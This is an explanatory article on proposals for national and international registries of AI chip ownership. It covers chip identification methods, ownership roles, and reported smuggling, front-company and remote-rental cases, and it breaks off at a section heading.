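# National and international registries of AI chip ownership

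## What an AI chip registry is and why it has been proposed

An AI chip registry is an official record of who holds each AI chip and where it is, updated when either changes. Governments and markets already keep similar records for cars, company shares and nuclear material, as a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk pointed out. No government keeps one for AI chips. Researchers first proposed one in 2023, both to let states check that others were obeying future limits on AI training and to help the United States find out when chips it bars from China end up there. A bill before the United States Congress and several draft treaties have since taken up the idea.

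### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has become a unit of measure. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing capacity of one H100.

These chips differ from the GPUs in gaming computers more in how fast they exchange data with each other than in raw speed. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of connected chips running for weeks or months (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*), and a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has much less capacity to exchange data with other chips.

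No single company makes an AI chip from start to finish. The four largest designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of the processors they design, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies. The last step is advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which according to Epoch AI allows denser connections than conventional packaging can achieve. Fabrication of the processor takes place roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging roughly eight weeks before.

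Packaging plants are a better place to count AI chips than fabrication plants. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. An inspector at a fabrication plant would therefore mostly see parts for phones and other products.

This concentration has lasted, with some signs of loosening. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC's advanced fabrication and packaging were still in short supply and that Nvidia and Apple took most of both. In July, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported that the shortage was pushing orders to other foundries and packaging firms, which would give inspectors more sites to watch. China is also building its own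 supply chain. The treaty draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges this but still judges it quite feasible to monitor existing chip production.

After packaging, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron build the chips into servers. A common model holds eight chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says assembly is much harder to trace because it involves many components and extends to countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. Large customers negotiate directly with Nvidia or a server maker, while smaller ones go through distributors. The buyer then installs the servers in its own data centre or in rented space. Four or five firms may have handled a chip before it is first used.

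### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or customer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences. Its October 2022 rules cut China off from the most powerful AI chips by setting thresholds for processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and which it could still sell in China.

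Under United States law, an export takes an item out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its use or user within one foreign country. The end-user is the party named on a licence as the chip's user. Diversion occurs when a chip goes to an unauthorised place or user.

A licence determines whether one shipment may go ahead, not what happens to the chip in the following years. Many shipments have not needed a licence. In 2023, for example, Nvidia could sell its best chips to cloud companies in much of South-East Asia without one. BIS does visit customers, but it carried out only about 1,000 such checks in 2021, across every kind of controlled good. As a result, according to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), BIS does not know where exported AI chips are or who is supposed to own them.

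### What a registry would record

Grunewald and Aird proposed requiring anyone who exports, reexports or transfers high-performance AI chips to give the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the chips' serial numbers and models, the end user, and the facility meant to house them. Later reports would record whether each chip was resold, damaged or retired.

Companies' own inventories are a poor substitute for a registry. Nvidia has records of its sales and a cloud company has a list of the chips in its racks, but each company's records cover only its own business. When one company sells a chip to another, the chip can disappear from the seller's records without appearing in anyone else's, and no outsider can tell.

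Location verification means checking, by visit or by signal, that a chip is where its record says it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill still before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Such a check establishes where a chip is, but not who owns it. It also requires a list of chips, because a verifier can notice a missing reply only if it knows which chips should respond.

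A declaration of data centres gives the total computing power at each site. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report where their large computing clusters were and how much computing power each contained. If 500 chips leave a declared building, the total falls, but the declaration does not identify which chips left or provide a way to recognise them elsewhere.

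### Origin of the proposal

Shavit, then at Harvard, came to the idea from arms control, asking how a government or a rival state could confirm that nobody had secretly carried out a forbidden training run. In Shavit's design, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, developers would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would compare the two on a random sample of chips. The sample is only as reliable as the list of chips it is drawn from, because a developer with a secret warehouse could present only the chips it had not used for forbidden training.

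Shavit calls such a registry a "chip owner directory". Monitors would count silicon wafers as they leave the fabrication plant and follow them through cutting and packaging. The most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When the finished chip reached its final owner, the directory would list its identifier under that owner's name, and the entry would change with every resale or loss. Shavit acknowledged as a weakness that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, some of which governments might never locate.

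In October 2023, two publications applied the idea of a registry to export enforcement. Grunewald and Aird's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy identified a precedent in a 1990s American reporting rule for high-performance computers. They expected that companies might object to so much central monitoring, but replied that major firms, and hardly any individuals, own these chips. The other publication, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), was a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It recommended that BIS pilot a registry together with random inspections, and collect the data through licences with a "presumption of approval", meaning that the agency grants them unless it finds a reason to refuse.

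Smuggling was a small trade in 2023. Grunewald and Aird guessed that a few hundred controlled chips would reach China that year, and that a determined effort could bring in about 5,500 in 2025, with an upper bound of 200,000. By June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) judged the trade large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power. These estimates are not directly comparable with Grunewald and Aird's, because Epoch AI adds up several years and counts a newer chip as more than one H100. Even so, the smuggling that the registry was meant to address has grown a great deal since 2023.

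*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes an international version of the registry. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors could use to detect diversion and decide who was liable. Its nineteen authors disagreed about which of the paper's policies were desirable, and they wanted answers about privacy and misuse by oppressive governments before anyone set up such a ledger.

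The proposals describe two different kinds of registry. A BIS list of exported chips would help catch smugglers but would omit chips that stay in the United States. A registry for a treaty between rivals would also have to include those chips.

### The argument for a registry

The case that runs through these works has five premises:

1. Training the most dangerous AI systems takes many specialised chips.
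2. Few firms make those chips, so officials can count them at the source.
3. Each chip can carry an identity that tells it apart from every other.
4. Officials can keep the record of each chip true as owners sell it, move it and scrap it.
5. Few such chips lie outside the record.

If all five hold, a government with the record would know who can train such systems but not who is training them, because the same chips are also used for harmless work.

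Much of the argument's appeal is that chips are easier to control than the data and algorithms AI also depends on. Anyone can copy those easily and almost for free, while chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, as Sastry and colleagues stress. But even if a registry had an identity for every chip, true entries and hardly any gaps, it could still be of little use if the first premise were wrong and a dangerous system took only a few dozen chips to train.

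### Whether dangerous AI will keep needing many chips

Training a leading model today may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. The number needed to reach any fixed level of ability is falling because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the computation required shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year.

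The width of that range matters. If a model takes N₀ chips today and the requirement shrinks by a factor of g each year, after t years it takes N₀/gᵗ chips of the same kind, running for the same time. Starting from 100,000 chips, a factor of 3 brings the number down to 1,000 in a little over four years, and a factor of 60 does so in under fourteen months. Nobody knows whether either rate will continue, and better chips would lower the count further.

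The leading models, however, keep growing. The computation used to train them has doubled about every six months (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so the most capable system at any given moment still takes an enormous number of chips. Whether this growth justifies tracking large holdings of chips depends on what makes a system dangerous. If the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else's defences, large holdings remain the thing to watch. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the largest computers to prepare defences before smaller ones catch up. If the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, efficiency gains will in time put it within reach of small holders, whatever the leaders are doing. The second reading seems safer for a government to plan on, but it gives less support to a registry.

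Developers might also spread one training run over many small sites. *Asterisk* considered an extreme case in 2023, in which GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was trained on laptops. This would have taken about 10,000 laptops running for a month. They would have cost $24 million, while the original training probably cost $4 million to $12 million, and the slow connections between them would have made the scheme unworkable anyway. Small clusters of AI chips are a more realistic option. Barnett lists possible responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers search for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might evade the search.

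Spreading chips across many sites undermines a registry less than it undermines a system of declaring data centres, because a registry tracks individual chips, so one owner's chips can still be counted together even if they are at fifty addresses. A registry fails when many owners pool their chips, or when the rules exempt small purchases, as Fist and Grunewald suggested for orders of eight chips or fewer.

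Consumer chips are a harder problem, because the proposals deliberately exclude them. Shavit thought it unacceptable to police people's personal computers, and accepted that inspectors would therefore be unable to detect training runs below a certain size. American export policy has had a similar problem. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, American policymakers underestimated how far developers could get with large quantities of weaker chips when they set the 2022 controls. Running a finished model would be even harder to detect than training one, since a system that took 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a handful.

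*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the most developed reply. It examines which parts of enforcement stop working as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. It concludes that tracking new chips from the factory works however small that number gets, because each chip has its own record. Theft in transit becomes more worthwhile, and enforcement costs rise with the number of possible violators, but neither makes tracking unworkable. Finding chips that were hidden from the start does stop working, because a small facility looks like any other building. The analysis covers only AI accelerators and sets aside legal and commercial obstacles.

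The reply is correct about keeping records, but it makes the argument depend more on the premise that few chips are unrecorded. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled capacity is 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough to equip at most six projects that use 100,000 per training run, or 660 projects that use 1,000 per run.

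## Which chips are covered and how a record is tied to a physical chip

Officials can't tell whether chips are missing from a registry until they settle what counts as one chip and which chips must be registered. Lawmakers can define both in a rule. Linking each entry to one physical chip is harder, because the person holding the chip may want to break the link.

### What counts as one chip

The piece of silicon that does the calculating is called a bare die. It goes into a package with its memory, then onto a circuit board, into a server and into a rack. A registry could use any of these as the unit it records.

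| Unit | What it makes easy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bare die | Counting can start at the fabrication plant | Some dies fail testing, and some products contain two, so the number of dies and the number of finished chips differ |
| Packaged chip | The record follows the smallest object that can do AI work | A heat sink covers the package, so an inspector has to dismantle it or switch it on |
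| Board | An inspector can read a printed serial number | A workshop can move the chip to another board and leave the number behind |
| Server | Entries match invoices and shipping papers | An owner can take chips out and leave the server in place |
| Rack | A large data centre needs few entries | Technicians change the contents of racks all the time |

Suppose a company registers 100 servers with eight chips each, then takes one chip out of every server and sells the 100 chips abroad. A registry of servers would not reveal the missing chips, because all 100 servers are still in place with the right numbers on them. An inspector with a registry of chips would find only 700 of the 800 listed.

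Registering individual chips rather than larger units means more paperwork, because chips fail and each replacement would need a report. Software can do some of this work. Intel runs a service that checks the identity of processors for cloud customers, and a single request can cover up to eight Nvidia GPUs and return a result for each.

A server, by contrast, often has no single identity. Nvidia's documentation for one of its switch systems lists separate private keys for the management controller, the switch and several other parts. A registry of servers would have to pick one part to stand for the whole machine, and an owner could move that part to another machine. The packaged chip therefore seems the best unit to register, with the board and server numbers recorded in its entry. If those numbers change without a report, an inspector has a reason to ask who swapped the parts.

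### Where the law draws the line

American export law sorts goods into numbered classes. Ansari names the two that matter here, 3A090 and 4A090, which use performance thresholds. The first is for chips and the second for computers that contain them. The version of 3A090 that BIS issued in October 2023 scores a chip by its "total processing performance":

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

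An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The 2023 rule covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more. It also covers some lower-scoring chips, depending on how much processing power they fit into each square millimetre, but only if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,300, so the rule covers it. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700 and falls outside the class because it is a gaming card below 4,800. About 34,000 of these slower cards have the same total score as 10,000 H100s. They would be much worse at training a large model, because they have less memory and slower connections, but a registry that copied the export class would list the H100s and leave these cards out entirely. Ansari notes that the export controls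 assume restricted buyers can be stopped from pooling weaker chips, but do not themselves provide a way to stop them.

The words "designed or marketed" are meant to exempt ordinary computer owners from the rules. But they depend partly on how a company advertises its product, so a maker that wanted to avoid registration could sell more of its chips as gaming or workstation cards. Nvidia, for example, uses the same die design in the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and in the L40, which it sells for data centres.

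A rule based on cluster size covers pooled chips of any model. Executive Order 14110 applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the order's threshold was about 100,000 H100s. One treaty draft sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents.

Cluster size is a poor way to decide which chips get a record when they leave the factory, because the manufacturer cannot know which cluster a chip will join and the owner can change its connections at any time. An owner can also stay below a limit of 16 chips by keeping 15 in each of 100 rooms. Cluster size is still a sensible trigger for requiring an owner to declare a site.

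Officials can easily remove a chip from the registry if it turns out to be harmless, but they may be unable to find and add one that has already passed through several buyers. This favours setting a low performance threshold for registering chips at the factory and removing small purchases later. The drawback is that makers and shops would have to file records for many chips that nobody needs to watch.

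### Printed labels and serial numbers

An ideal identifier would be hard to remove, hard to copy and easy to read from a distance. Printed labels have none of these properties. Every Nvidia GPU has a sticker with a serial number and a bar code, according to the company's customer guide (Nvidia, 2023). An inspector who reads the sticker can't be sure it belongs to that GPU, because anyone with a printer can forge one, and moving a real sticker from another GPU is even easier.

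The same guide shows how to read the serial number through software, either with the command-line tool nvidia-smi or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer used to manage the machine. Nvidia's manual for the tool treats the board's serial number and the GPU's "UUID", a long number meant to be unique worldwide, as different identifiers, so a registry has to specify which one to record.

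Gaming cards may have no serial number that software can read. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a user checked outputs that others had posted and found that GeForce cards always showed "N/A". Several companies make these cards, and the user pointed out that cards from different companies could have the same serial number unless Nvidia coordinated the numbering.

An identifying number read by software is better evidence than one on a sticker, because reading it normally requires a working device. But the owner controls the computer that reports the number and can change its software to report a false one. This takes programming skill but no laboratory, and once someone has written the program, using it on a thousand machines takes little more effort than using it on one.

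### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The following account of the prosecutors' allegations comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's summary, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

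Liaw and Chang had a company in South-East Asia order servers as if for its own use, and it bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The company received the servers through Taiwan, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

To hide this, the defendants and their partners filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, physical copies that did not work. They tried to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff with them when the company audited its customer in August 2025. The group later prepared some of the same dummies for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. The department calls this an attempt to pass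 the inspection and does not say whether it worked.

The alleged deception involved more than the stickers. Super Micro's compliance team had put shipments on hold and begun audits as the customer's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as though the customer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

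Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in August that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, 2026).

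If the allegations are true, a registry of serial numbers would not have caught the scheme by itself. The entries would have listed genuine serial numbers, a real company as the buyer and a real warehouse as the location, and an inspector comparing stickers with the list would have found a match. If the inspector had been able to switch on a single server and query its chips for their IDs, the dummies would have failed that check immediately.

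The indictment added urgency to the chip security bill in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote a week after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

### Device attestation

Device attestation replaces the readable number with a secret private key. The maker builds the key into the chip, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but making one requires the private key. If the verifier includes a new random number in every request, a forger cannot reuse the chip's earlier replies.

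Nvidia says the hardware this process relies on is built into the H100's die. If it were on a separate chip, a thief could unsolder that chip and attach it to something else. When the H100 starts in its "confidential computing" mode, it records and signs measurements of its firmware and settings. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to Nvidia.

A valid reply is evidence that a working device with this particular key produced it, and that Nvidia issued the key. It does not show who owns the device. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the reply does not show where the device is. Some proposals would, however, estimate distance by timing these signed replies.

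Forging attestation requires extracting the key from the chip. This is far more expensive than moving a sticker, though perhaps not too expensive for a government. Nvidia designed the system mainly to protect customers' data from other software and cloud operators. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) explains that Nvidia did not design it to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. The paper cites published work in which researchers used ion beams and laser microscopes to extract secrets from other kinds of chips.

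How much this matters depends on the cost per chip. If every chip has its own key, an attacker has to repeat the work for each one and may ruin some in the process. A smuggler seeking a profit would probably find other methods cheaper, but a state that wanted to hide a thousand chips from treaty inspectors might accept the expense.

The arrangement also depends on trusting Nvidia. Anyone who obtained the company's signing keys could create unlimited valid identities. Outsiders have trouble judging how strong the system is because Nvidia has not published full specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) tries to piece the design together from scattered sources. The United States government may be content to trust an American company, but China would have less reason to do so under a treaty, and the United States would have the same doubts about keys issued by a Chinese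 chipmaker.

### Fingerprints in the silicon

No two chips are manufactured exactly alike. Tee and Happel propose to identify GPUs by these small differences, so that an inspector would not need to rely on a stored key. The maker would measure each chip before selling it and record the results. Later, a trusted server would have the chip repeat the measurement and compare the new results with the recorded ones.

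The method fingerprints a GPU by recording the order in which its parts reach a shared counter. A GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, that work at the same time. The program runs one thread on each of them, and each thread tries to read the counter and add one to it. The value a thread reads depends on when it arrives, and tiny differences in the hardware affect the order. The values from many rounds form the fingerprint.

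If a chip always gave the same fingerprint, a smuggler could record it once and replay it. The program therefore takes a starting number, or seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint from the same chip. The maker would record fingerprints for many seeds, and the verifier would use each seed only once.

Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s, which they rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For every GPU and seed, eight runs served as the filed record and two as later checks. To compare fingerprints *a* and *b*, they added up the differences between corresponding values:

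d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

They then took the filed fingerprint with the smallest distance as the match. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match from two runs, they were right every time (interval 98.5% to 100%).

These are good results for 24 chips, but a registry might hold millions. Twenty-four chips form only 276 pairs. Even if none of those pairs looked alike, the true rate of lookalike pairs could still be as high as about 1%, by the common statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. The real uncertainty is greater because the same chips appear in many pairs. If only one pair in a thousand looked alike, each chip in a registry of a million would have about a thousand lookalikes, and a smuggler could leave one of them behind to pass as the missing chip.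 More measurements per chip should lower the rate, and Tee and Happel expect a larger registry to need them.

Their test also did not show whether fingerprints last through several years of use, in which chips heat up, travel and restart many times. Tee and Happel list these conditions for further study. The test did not include any attempts to cheat, either. An adversary might defeat the check by finding a way to run the program faster or to simulate a missing chip. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an adversary who had beaten the known ones would still have to worry about new ones.

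Another experiment, with even less evidence, also suggests that cards of the same model can be distinguished. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measures how long each small processor on two such cards takes to reach a shared memory. The averages were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the processors differed enough for a classifier to tell the cards apart every time. However, the experiment covered only two cards, and they ran different driver software.

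Earlier work on web browsers involved many more devices. University researchers tested a GPU-fingerprinting technique called DrawnApart on 2,550 devices and found that it extended the time a website could track a device from 17.5 days to 28, according to Bitdefender's *Researchers discover how to use GPU-based fingerprinting for user tracking*. Browsers change more often than chips do, so this result does not predict how long a registry could recognise a chip, but 28 days is far shorter than the years a registry would need.

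Copying a fingerprint should in principle be harder than copying a key, since a forger would have to reproduce the behaviour of a particular chip, but nobody will know whether it is until experts have seriously tried to break the method. For now, an inspector would do better to ask for both a signature and a fingerprint, because someone who steals a chip's key may not have the chip itself.

### When the identifiers disagree

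Suppose a workshop takes a chip and its memory off a damaged board and solders them to a new one. The printed label and the board's serial number stay with the old board. The secret key moves with the chip, and the fingerprint should too, although Tee and Happel did not test chips that had been through the heat of removal and resoldering. A registry based on board numbers would still list the damaged board but have no record of the new board carrying the working chip. A registry based on keys could still be used to identify the chip, and the owner would only have to report the new board.

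A duplicate serial number should be detectable, but only if both objects carrying it come to the registry's attention. In the scheme that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, dummies carried the serial numbers of real servers that were in China, where nobody was going to report them. Copied keys create the same problem, because a verifier would receive one correct reply, from the copy, and have no sign that another device had the same key. A fingerprint check could expose the copy if the maker had filed the original's fingerprint before the theft.

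Repairs complicate the records even when everyone is honest. A customer who returns a faulty chip may receive a replacement with a different number. Unless the registry links the two numbers, the customer will seem to have lost one chip and acquired another from an unknown source. Dishonest owners could also claim that any missing chip had been returned. The simplest remedy is to keep the old entry open under the customer's name until the manufacturer confirms that it has received the chip.

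A repair can also make a genuine chip fail attestation. Some Nvidia GPUs can permanently switch off faulty memory channels and keep working normally. This changes the measurements that the verifier checks, and Nvidia warned customers that driver versions before r550.127.05 would not recognise the change as legitimate. An inspector with old software might therefore mistake a repaired chip for a tampered one, so inspectors should investigate a failed check before accusing anyone.

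Many older chips cannot take part in attestation. The A100, which Nvidia sold before the H100, lacks the confidential computing mode, and nobody can add a secret key to its silicon now. Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on such chips, or record fingerprints while the owner runs the program in front of them. Either method would identify a chip only from that day on, and could not show whether it was the same A100 the owner bought in 2021.

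For many purposes that gap is tolerable. Working A100s can all do the same calculations, so if two registered owners accidentally swap theirs, each still has the same computing power. A swap is dangerous when one of the items is fake or was never registered.

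## Owner, holder and user are different people

In the data-centre business, a chip's buyer, holder and user are often different companies, but most registry proposals refer to the chip's "owner" as if they were the same. Which company a government needs to find depends on what it wants to do, so a registry can identify every chip correctly and still list the wrong company.

### Five roles in one cluster

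Suppose an investment fund wants to earn money from 2,000 H100s. It sets up a company solely to own the chips, so that the fund's other assets are safe if the venture fails. A bank lends this company most of the purchase price. The company puts the servers in a landlord's building in Malaysia and hires a cloud firm to run them. The cloud firm rents the whole cluster to an AI developer in another country, whose staff use it remotely.

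| Role | Meaning | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Has title to the chip | The special company | Who must account for a missing chip? |
| Beneficial owner | In the end controls the legal owner and profits from the chip | The fund | Who would feel a fine? |
| Holder | Has the hardware on its premises | The landlord | Who could move the chip, or let an inspector in? |
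| Operator | Runs the machines and decides who can log in | The cloud firm | Who could cut off a user? |
| Remote customer | Uses the chip over a network | The developer | Who could train a model on it? |

A company that trains its own models on its own chips in its own building fills all five roles. The bank in the example fills none of them, but it can usually seize the chips if the special company stops paying.

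The legal owner is the easiest of the five to find but may be the least useful to punish. The special company's only assets are its chips, so a government that fines it after someone has smuggled them away may collect nothing.

The existing proposals differ in which roles they would record. Shavit's directory and the registry described in Asterisk both list the owner. In the Asterisk proposal, a second system would cover use. It would require anyone with a large number of chips to register each training run in advance, and data centres to check who their customers were. Grunewald and Aird propose recording the end user and the building. The Chip Security Act also uses the term "end user", which in the example could mean either the cloud firm or the developer.

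### Front companies

A front company trades in its own name on behalf of someone who wants to stay hidden. The largest reported case in the chip trade involves Huawei, a Chinese technology company that makes the Ascend line of AI chips. American export controls bar TSMC from manufacturing such chips for Huawei.

In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported that TSMC had made chips for shell companies acting on Huawei's behalf. According to the CSIS passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million logic dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei now had all of them. TSMC stopped shipping to the intermediaries after the scheme came to light and began an internal investigation. A later CSIS paper, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*,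 says only that Huawei "allegedly" obtained the chips through front companies.

The number of dies is uncertain, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts it at more than 2.9 million. The evidence of where they came from is stronger. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips and concluded that TSMC had made the dies inside. Each 910C contains two logic dies, according to Epoch AI, so 2 million dies would make at most a million of these chips.

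If a registry had existed at the time, TSMC would have entered each die under the name of the company that ordered it, and that company would have confirmed the purchase. The invoices and shipping papers would have matched the entry. A shell company is legally a real company, so an official who compared the documents would have found nothing wrong. Up to 2.9 million entries would have named an owner that was buying for someone else.

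Device attestation would not have helped either. Nvidia's keys are useful because Nvidia has no reason to disguise its own chips. Here the hidden buyer also designed the chips, so it could have left the keys out or registered them under the shell company's name. For attestation to work, TSMC would have had to mark the dies itself.

If the TSMC die that TechInsights found in a Huawei product had carried an identifier, it would have led investigators to the company that ordered the die, and from there to every other die ordered under the same name. But by then Huawei might already have had most of those dies.

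A registry that began at the packaging stage could have missed the finished chips. Huawei had stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), so it could package the TSMC-made dies in China, where American inspectors would not count them.

BIS has since made manufacturers rely less on what a customer tells them. Fabrication and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the firm can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed some of the ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to the American law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access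 and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A manufacturer can judge a chip's design better than it can judge a customer's hidden backers. But the remaining exceptions still depend partly on the parent, which a front company is set up to hide.

A Chinese company may be able to obtain chips openly through a foreign subsidiary. Since 2023, American rules have required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. After the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader set of chip rules, some people doubted that this requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting question of whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to obtain processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, without the required licences. BIS responded with guidance that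 the requirement had been in force throughout. A registry would have correctly listed such a subsidiary as a Malaysian company, and an official would have had no reason to investigate it unless the entry also named the parent.

### Remote rental

A registry can be accurate and still not show who uses the chips, because owners can rent them out. In the example of the 2,000 H100s, the special company does own the chips and they are in Malaysia, so an inspector could visit every week and find all of them. If the developer is in Beijing, it can still train a model on them as if they were in its own building, apart from some connection delay. CSIS makes the same point about location checks, noting that a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

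Until recently this was mostly lawful. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one abroad.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is one of many in South-East Asia that give Chinese customers remote access to advanced Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts of data-centre capacity from DayOne. That is enough power for roughly 13,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the cooling.

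A Chinese company also had a financial interest in Speedmatrix's equipment. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes corporate records showing that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The pledge gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations, and it was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, has alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. The corporate records do not establish that those payments were made.

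A registry of owners would have missed this link, because a company with a claim on equipment does not own it. But reporters found the pledge in Malaysian corporate records. If a chip registry stored each owner's company registration number, officials could run the same search routinely. They would need to interpret the results carefully, since banks also take this kind of security from ordinary cloud companies.

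On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex on its Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules. Some of the allegations are that chips physically went to China, which an inspector with a good registry might discover, but the rental business would have left nothing for an inspector to find.

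### The American rule on remote access

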